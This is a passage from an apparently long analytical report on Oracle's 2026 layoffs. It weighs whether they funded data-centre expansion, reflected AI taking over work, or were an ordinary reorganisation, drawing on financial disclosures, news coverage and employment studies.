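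Operating cash flow almost tripled, from $8.1 billion to $23.1 billion. Layoffs can explain very little of the increase, because employing 21,000 fewer people at $160,000 a year each would save less than $1 billion a quarter. Oracle credited strong operating income, but that was less than a third of the cash flow. Customers' prepayments, which raise operating cash flow before Oracle has earned the revenue, probably made up much of the rest. They had already brought in $4.6 billion in fiscal 2026.

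Under most of the large AI deals Oracle added between December 2025 and May 2026, customers either paid in advance for the chips or bought and supplied the chips themselves. By June, these arrangements covered $75 billion of hardware. Oracle said in its March results release that it expected to need no new capital for the AI contracts it had signed that quarter, and in September it said much the same about another $30 billion. If customers pay for the chips on new contracts, Oracle has less need to cut staff to fund them.

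Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also cut jobs in Washington state in 2026, and Moody's rates all three above Oracle. This suggests that a company need not be close to a junk rating to make such cuts. All three also spend heavily on AI, so the comparison does not rule out a link between layoffs and data-centre spending.

### Why the backlog does not settle the matter

Oracle's remaining performance obligations, the contracted revenue it has yet to earn, reached $664 billion at the end of August, almost ten times its fiscal 2026 revenue. Oracle must build data-centre capacity before it can earn most of this revenue, so the contracts increase its need for cash now.

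The $75 billion of prepaid and customer-supplied hardware, equal to about 12 percent of the backlog in June, only partly reduces Oracle's need for financing. Oracle has to finance much of the rest, including buildings and networks, and customers who prepay for chips will owe it less later.

OpenAI is the largest known risk. If most of its $300 billion contract is still to be delivered, OpenAI accounts for up to 45 percent of Oracle's backlog. Oracle signed the deal before it began to report large contracts with prepaid or customer-supplied chips, so it may have to fund much of the $156 billion TD Cowen estimated itself. If OpenAI paid late or used less capacity than planned, Oracle would still owe interest on its bonds and rent on its leased data centres. Lower staff costs would leave it with slightly more money to cover those payments.

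Oracle's shares fell 8.5 percent in the session after its June results, according to FN2, even though profit had beaten forecasts. *Oracle's AI investments spook investors despite impressive earnings and revenue beats* (Wheatley, 2026) attributed the fall to the company's spending. By late October the shares were down about a third since the start of the year.

### What Oracle and outside analysts said

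Oracle's executives have talked about limiting the company's borrowing but have not publicly presented the layoffs as the way to do it. In December 2025, co-chief executive Clayton Magouyrk committed Oracle to keeping an investment-grade credit rating (above junk). Some analysts expected the company to raise more than $100 billion, but Magouyrk thought it would need less, "if not substantially less". On the March 2026 results call, executives neither confirmed nor denied reports of mass layoffs, according to BenefitsPRO.

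Oracle came closer to making the connection in its June results, which attributed record adjusted operating income partly to "operating efficiency actions taken during the quarter". That quarter included the March cuts. Oracle also said it reinvested some of the plan's savings in its cloud business. These statements support the modest claim that the cuts helped finance data centres, but they do not show that data-centre costs determined how many people lost their jobs.

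After the March round, Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, wrote that Oracle was "clearly choosing GPUs over people". It based this partly on TD Cowen's forecast, which it treated as a count of jobs already cut. The firm also gave another possible reason, that Oracle was shrinking to a suitable size after buying Cerner. This may explain some of the losses in Oracle Health, but it is a weaker explanation for cuts to cloud engineers and to product teams in India four years after the purchase.

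On 28 October 2026, six weeks after the September round began, Oracle's chief financial officer, Hilary Maxson, told investors that the company would raise no more than $20 billion before June 2030, split evenly between debt and shares. The summer share sale had left the same amount still to be raised from the $40 billion planned for fiscal 2027. According to trend.at's *Oracle beruhigt Anleger mit Cashflow-Prognose* (2026), Maxson expected free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and to exceed $30 billion in fiscal 2029, as capital expenditure falls. Oracle would then pay for its own growth. Analysts had expected free cash flow to still be negative in fiscal 2029, and the shares rose by as much as 14 percent that day.

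The limit on new borrowing is the best support for the financing argument. Oracle intends to add seven gigawatts of data-centre capacity in about two years, and Dina reports that it is counting on suppliers' credit, customers' prepayments and customers' own hardware to reduce the cash it needs upfront. The rest must come from its savings, the last $20 billion or its operations. With so little new borrowing allowed, saving even $1 billion or $2 billion a year on payroll would help. But Oracle announced the limit after the layoffs and has not disclosed whether it planned the two together.

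Oracle's profit targets give it another reason to keep staff costs down, and that reason would remain after the construction peak. Oracle (2026) forecasts fiscal 2030 revenue of at least $225 billion, more than three times the fiscal 2026 figure, and an adjusted operating margin of at least 40 percent, compared with about 43 percent in fiscal 2026. Renting out computing power is less profitable than Oracle's older software business, and its growth helped push the cloud and software division's margin down from 63 to 59 percent in one year. To keep its overall margin at 40 percent or more, Oracle will probably have to let its other costs, including pay, grow much more slowly than its revenue.

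As of 5 December 2026, Oracle had not published its results for the quarter that ended on 30 November, the first to include the September layoffs. The restructuring charge in those results should give a better idea of how much the layoffs cost. Most of the payroll savings will come in later quarters.

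## Whether AI replaced the work

Oracle has told investors that AI lets it write software with fewer people and that its use of AI has reduced the workforce. It has not said how many jobs it cut for that reason, in September or in any earlier round. AI tools probably took over some programming and support work. But Oracle also cut salespeople, customer managers and a worker who kept AI chips running. A change in what the company sells or a need to save money explains those cuts better.

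### What Oracle has said about AI and jobs

Oracle made its clearest statement on this in its quarterly results release of 10 March 2026, three weeks before the March round of layoffs. It wrote that AI models had become so efficient at generating code that it had been reorganising product development into smaller groups, and that the technology was enabling it to "build more software in less time with fewer people" (Oracle, 2026).

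That claim covers only product development, and Oracle was also making a case to investors. It also said AI coding was making its online business applications cheaper to build, more competitive and more profitable. It did not say how many teams it had shrunk or how much more software those teams had produced.

Oracle went further in its June annual report, in the section warning investors about risks. It said it adjusts its workforce in response to changes in management, products and strategy, performance issues, acquisitions and other considerations. In a separate sentence, it added that using AI across its operations had "resulted, and may continue to result" in job reductions. This statement covers more than programming, but it doesn't indicate how many jobs were cut because of AI.

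Some coverage left out the other reasons Oracle gave. TechRepublic's *Oracle Cuts 21,000 Jobs as It Rebuilds Around AI* placed Oracle's sentence about AI directly after the fall in headcount, and the headline on Halverson's article about 741 Seattle layoffs said Oracle was "blaming AI" for them. Oracle's sentence does not mention Seattle or state how many positions AI affected. American Bazaar (2026), a US news site, listed all the reasons and noted that Oracle had not said how many positions each one affected.

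Elsewhere in the annual report, Oracle wrote that most of the initiatives under its 2026 Restructuring Plan supported its continued emphasis on cloud products. This is the closest it has come to ranking its reasons, but cloud products are a broad category for a company that earns 51 percent of its revenue from the cloud. According to TechRepublic, Oracle gave the BBC a similar explanation in June, saying it would "continually balance" as its cloud and AI businesses grew.

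In a disclosure on 11 September, Oracle raised the plan's expected cost to $2.8 billion. According to *甲骨文重组计划成本上限增至28亿美元，将进一步推进AI应用* (2026), from the Chinese business news service 界面, Oracle said the plan was meant to carry out strategic changes and improve efficiency, partly by adopting AI in some functions. Oracle had given almost the same description in June, so the disclosure added little to its explanation.

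The layoff email three days later cited only business needs and organisational change. The omission of AI proves little, because Oracle also left AI out of the March email, sent three weeks after it told investors that it needed fewer people because of AI.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

If AI tools now do the work, Oracle should be able to produce as much without replacing the people it laid off. If the layoffs were meant to support data centres, Oracle needed the money or the posts elsewhere, whether or not the old work still gets done. Oracle could also have cut the jobs for neither reason, in an ordinary reorganisation such as dropping a product, merging two teams or removing a layer of managers.

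| | AI does the work | Money or posts move to data centres | Ordinary reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs cut | Coding, testing, routine support | Older products and costly staff | Duplicated roles, weak products, poor performers |
| Hiring | Few replacements, some AI specialists | Construction, power and cloud staff | Similar jobs in other teams |
| Output | Holds steady or rises | Grows in cloud, may shrink elsewhere | Falls mainly where Oracle drops products |
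| Contractors and cheaper countries | Little need for either | Useful if they cost less | Common |

Why Oracle cut a job is a separate question from whether AI replaced the work, so a financial motive does not rule out automation. Suppose AI tools let four engineers do what five did before, and Oracle uses the fifth salary to pay interest on the bonds that fund its data centres. Oracle would have cut the job to free up money, and AI would have let it manage without the fifth engineer.

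### The jobs Oracle cut

Oracle claims its largest gains from AI in programming, so if AI had replaced workers, research and development should have shrunk faster than the rest of the company. Headcount there fell by about 14 percent in fiscal 2026, barely more than the 13 percent fall across the company. Sales and marketing lost about 19 percent of its staff. AI can help salespeople write proposals and prepare for meetings, but Oracle has not claimed that it replaced them.

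Changes in the business may explain the sales cuts better. Revenue from new software licences fell 9 percent that year, while much of the growth in contracts came from a few very large AI deals. Signing one customer for billions of dollars takes fewer salespeople than selling database licences to thousands.

The number of general and administrative staff, who include finance, legal and personnel teams, fell from about 12,000 to 11,000, or roughly 8 percent. Much of their work involves documents and routine requests, which AI tools can handle. But Oracle rounds these figures to the nearest thousand, so the real fall could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 16 percent. That range is too wide to support or weaken the explanation that AI replaced their work.

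All these figures predate the September round. The best evidence on individual roles in that round is Millward's review of LinkedIn posts. Some of the work in those posts suits AI well. One software engineer had moved an application's interface from version 14 of a code library to version 20 and fixed what the upgrade broke. An AI coding tool could do much of this work, because such upgrades involve many similar edits that automated tests can check.

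It is harder to tell whether AI replaced the support engineer who analysed logs with AI tools. The tools may have let a smaller team handle the same number of faults, or Oracle may have cut the post for another reason and left colleagues with a longer queue.

Other roles fit the AI explanation less well. Customer success work depended partly on long relationships with particular clients, and the programme manager for graphics processors had to get failed equipment running again. AI can help with both jobs, but neither closely resembles the code generation that Oracle described in March.

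How Oracle planned the cuts also suggests that budgets mattered. The August reports summarised by Tom's Hardware described percentage reductions for teams and a deadline for the savings. A company that had automated particular tasks would probably start with the people doing them. Still, Oracle may have set higher percentages for teams where it expected AI to save the most time.

Former employees' accounts do not establish whether AI replaced the work. The LinkedIn profiles describe people's jobs but don't cover what happened to the work afterwards. The former employee in India who expected Oracle to hire more contract staff was describing cheaper labour rather than automation, and may not have known how Oracle chose the jobs to cut.

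### Hiring for AI and data centres

Oracle was still hiring for AI and data-centre roles, according to the headline of Hale's article, which suggests that it was moving posts towards its growing business. Fortune described the same aim in March, citing a Bloomberg report that Oracle was considering thousands of layoffs to rebalance its workforce as it moved from software licensing to cloud infrastructure. Bloomberg also linked some of the planned cuts to AI, so its reporting supports both explanations.

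The group that runs Oracle's cloud and supports its software shrank by about a tenth in fiscal 2026, when it should have grown if Oracle were moving many jobs into cloud work. Oracle reports the two kinds of staff together, so larger cuts in software support may have hidden hiring in data centres. But new data-centre jobs clearly did not make up for the jobs lost elsewhere.

Data centres need a lot of money but few permanent staff. Outside companies do much of the construction, and once a site opens, a fairly small team can look after thousands of chips. Oracle could therefore have moved a good deal of its budget from salaries to data centres without creating many new jobs there.

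Oracle's hiring of AI specialists does not show that AI replaced anyone, because Oracle sells AI products and would need people to build them even if its own programmers never used AI coding tools. Oracle warned in its annual report that people with AI computing expertise were becoming harder to recruit and that it might not succeed in retraining its current employees. It could therefore lay off an accounting-software developer and hire an AI engineer because it needs different skills, without having automated the developer's work.

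### Contractors and cheaper countries

Oracle says in its annual report that it controls expenses by hiring in countries where skilled people cost less. But its foreign workforce shrank in fiscal 2026 along with its American one, which would not be expected if it were simply moving American jobs abroad. The American share of employees fell from about 36 percent to 35 percent, so there was at most a slight shift abroad.

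The September cuts in India are further evidence against a general move to cheaper countries. They are also harder to explain if Oracle cut jobs only to save cash, because an engineer in Bengaluru usually costs much less than one in Seattle. Oracle would have to lay off more people in India to save the same amount, which would disrupt its products more. AI coding tools, by contrast, can reduce the need for programmers in both places at once, and Moneycontrol's sources said product engineering lost the most Indian jobs.

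Reorganising global teams would also produce cuts in both countries. If Oracle stopped developing a product with engineers in Seattle and Bengaluru, it could lay off people in both cities without automating anything. The Indian cuts are therefore stronger evidence against offshoring than for AI replacing the work.

In a notice quoted by KIRO 7, Oracle told Washington state that it was not moving or contracting out the 359 positions there. The statement is evidence that those jobs were not offshored, but it does not establish whether AI took over the work.

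The statement does not cover the rest of the company. In Oracle's services division, employee costs fell by $54 million in fiscal 2026, while spending on outside contractors rose by $37 million. Oracle does not say whether the contractors took over work from people it had laid off, and the division may have needed some of them because its revenue grew by 10 percent. Both amounts are also small compared with the division's $4.2 billion of expenses. Even so, having fewer employees did not always mean that Oracle needed less human labour.

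Rhos Dyke, the founder of Acropolis Advisors, which helps customers use Oracle's products, told Millward that the layoffs could send more business to firms like Acropolis. Dyke also thought they might be a sign that AI tools were replacing some of Oracle's own engineers. Both could happen in different parts of the company, but if a customer now pays Acropolis for help that Oracle's staff used to provide, people are still doing that work.

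### Whether output held up

Oracle's revenue has grown quickly while its workforce has shrunk. Revenue per employee, based on year-end headcount, rose 35 percent, from about $354,000 in fiscal 2025 to about $478,000 in fiscal 2026. But almost four fifths of the new revenue came from cloud infrastructure, which grows mainly when Oracle installs more chips and rents them out, so revenue per employee would probably have risen even if no programmer at Oracle used AI.

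Excluding cloud infrastructure, revenue grew by about 4 percent while total headcount fell by 13 percent. This is a better sign that Oracle could manage with fewer people, but still weak evidence that AI did the work of those who left. Customers pay for support and online applications under existing contracts, and many would keep paying for some time even if Oracle improved its products more slowly.

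Oracle made a large round of layoffs on 31 March 2026 and operated without those employees for the last two months of its March-to-May quarter. It reported that services revenue rose 13 percent that quarter from a year earlier and hardware revenue rose 9 percent, so the layoffs evidently did not cause an immediate drop in business. But two months is too short to show whether software projects fell behind or whether Oracle lacked experienced engineers when something went wrong.

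Oracle's accounts for fiscal 2027 should provide a better test of whether AI replaced many programmers. If it did, staff costs in research and development should fall while the department's output holds steady. Those costs rose by $234 million in fiscal 2026, although the department had about 7,000 fewer people by the end of the year. Higher share-award costs accounted for roughly $167 million of the increase, and many people laid off in March stayed on the payroll until late May.

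Spending on computer equipment for research and development also rose, by $132 million. Oracle does not say what the equipment was for. Some of the money could have paid for running AI coding tools, in which case Oracle was spending more on machines as it cut staff, but developers also need computers to build and test AI products for customers.

Oracle has not published the figures needed to test its March claim about building "more software", such as how many features each team released before and after it adopted AI, how long they took and how many faults customers found. Outsiders can see that Oracle's business kept growing, but without such figures they cannot tell how much of the former employees' work AI now does.

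### What studies of AI and programming jobs suggest

Research on other companies suggests that AI affects hiring before it leads to mass layoffs of experienced staff. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the United States, to compare workers by age and by how much of their work AI could do. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected whole companies. Employment of software developers in that age group was nearly 20 percent below its late-2022 peak by July 2025. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

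*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) found a similar pattern in résumés and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. After companies adopted generative AI, they employed fewer junior staff than companies that had not, mainly because they hired fewer people rather than because more people left. Companies that adopt AI may differ from others in ways the researchers could not fully measure, but the result fits the payroll data.

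Oracle's withdrawal of job offers to Indian students in spring 2026 fits this pattern, but its layoffs of people with 12 or 26 years at the company fit it less well. Its annual reports contain only a small sign of a shift towards experienced staff. The reported share of employees who had been there for at least ten years rose from 30 percent in May 2025 to 31 percent a year later, which could result from rounding or from slower hiring for reasons unrelated to AI.

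Companies can also misjudge how much time AI saves. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each task. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown doesn't show what they could do at Oracle in 2026. But the programmers' misjudgement is still a good reason to want evidence beyond Oracle's own assessment.

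Both employment studies use data that end in 2025, so they cannot rule out that the much better AI tools of 2026 replaced experienced engineers as well as beginners.

### The charge that companies blame AI

Critics accuse companies of "AI washing" when they attribute layoffs to AI but had other reasons. In January 2026, the consultancy Oxford Economics said it suspected some firms of presenting layoffs as a sign of technological progress to avoid admitting to weak demand or past overhiring. It also argued that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, productivity across the economy should be growing faster than it was.

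Weak demand is a poor explanation for Oracle's September layoffs, because its revenue had just risen 30 percent in a year. Oracle may have overhired. It may also have cut jobs to reassure lenders, with talk of AI productivity making the cuts sound more attractive.

Oracle also has a commercial reason to exaggerate, because it sells AI tools and its own layoffs could help persuade customers that the tools work. Dyke made a similar point to Millward, describing the possible replacement of Oracle's engineers as "a powerful proof point" for the technology. The company made its strongest claims about AI to investors, who stand to gain from lower costs, and did not mention AI in the emails to the people who lost their jobs.

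The Next Web (2026) takes a more favourable view of Oracle's statements. It argues that most companies call layoffs restructuring and say that AI helps workers without replacing them, whereas Oracle acknowledged replacing workers with AI in a filing to the US securities regulator. The claim is more credible because a company can face legal action for misleading investors in such a filing, so Oracle probably had evidence that AI had led to at least some job cuts.

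But the legal risk gives Oracle little reason to say how many jobs AI replaced. A vague statement that AI has reduced the workforce is easy to defend, while a specific number could turn out to be wrong. The Next Web describes Oracle and other large technology companies as moving money from payroll to data centres, which is different from using AI to do the work. Oracle's admission is good evidence that AI replaced some employees before June 2026, but it does not show how many of the September layoffs happened for that reason.
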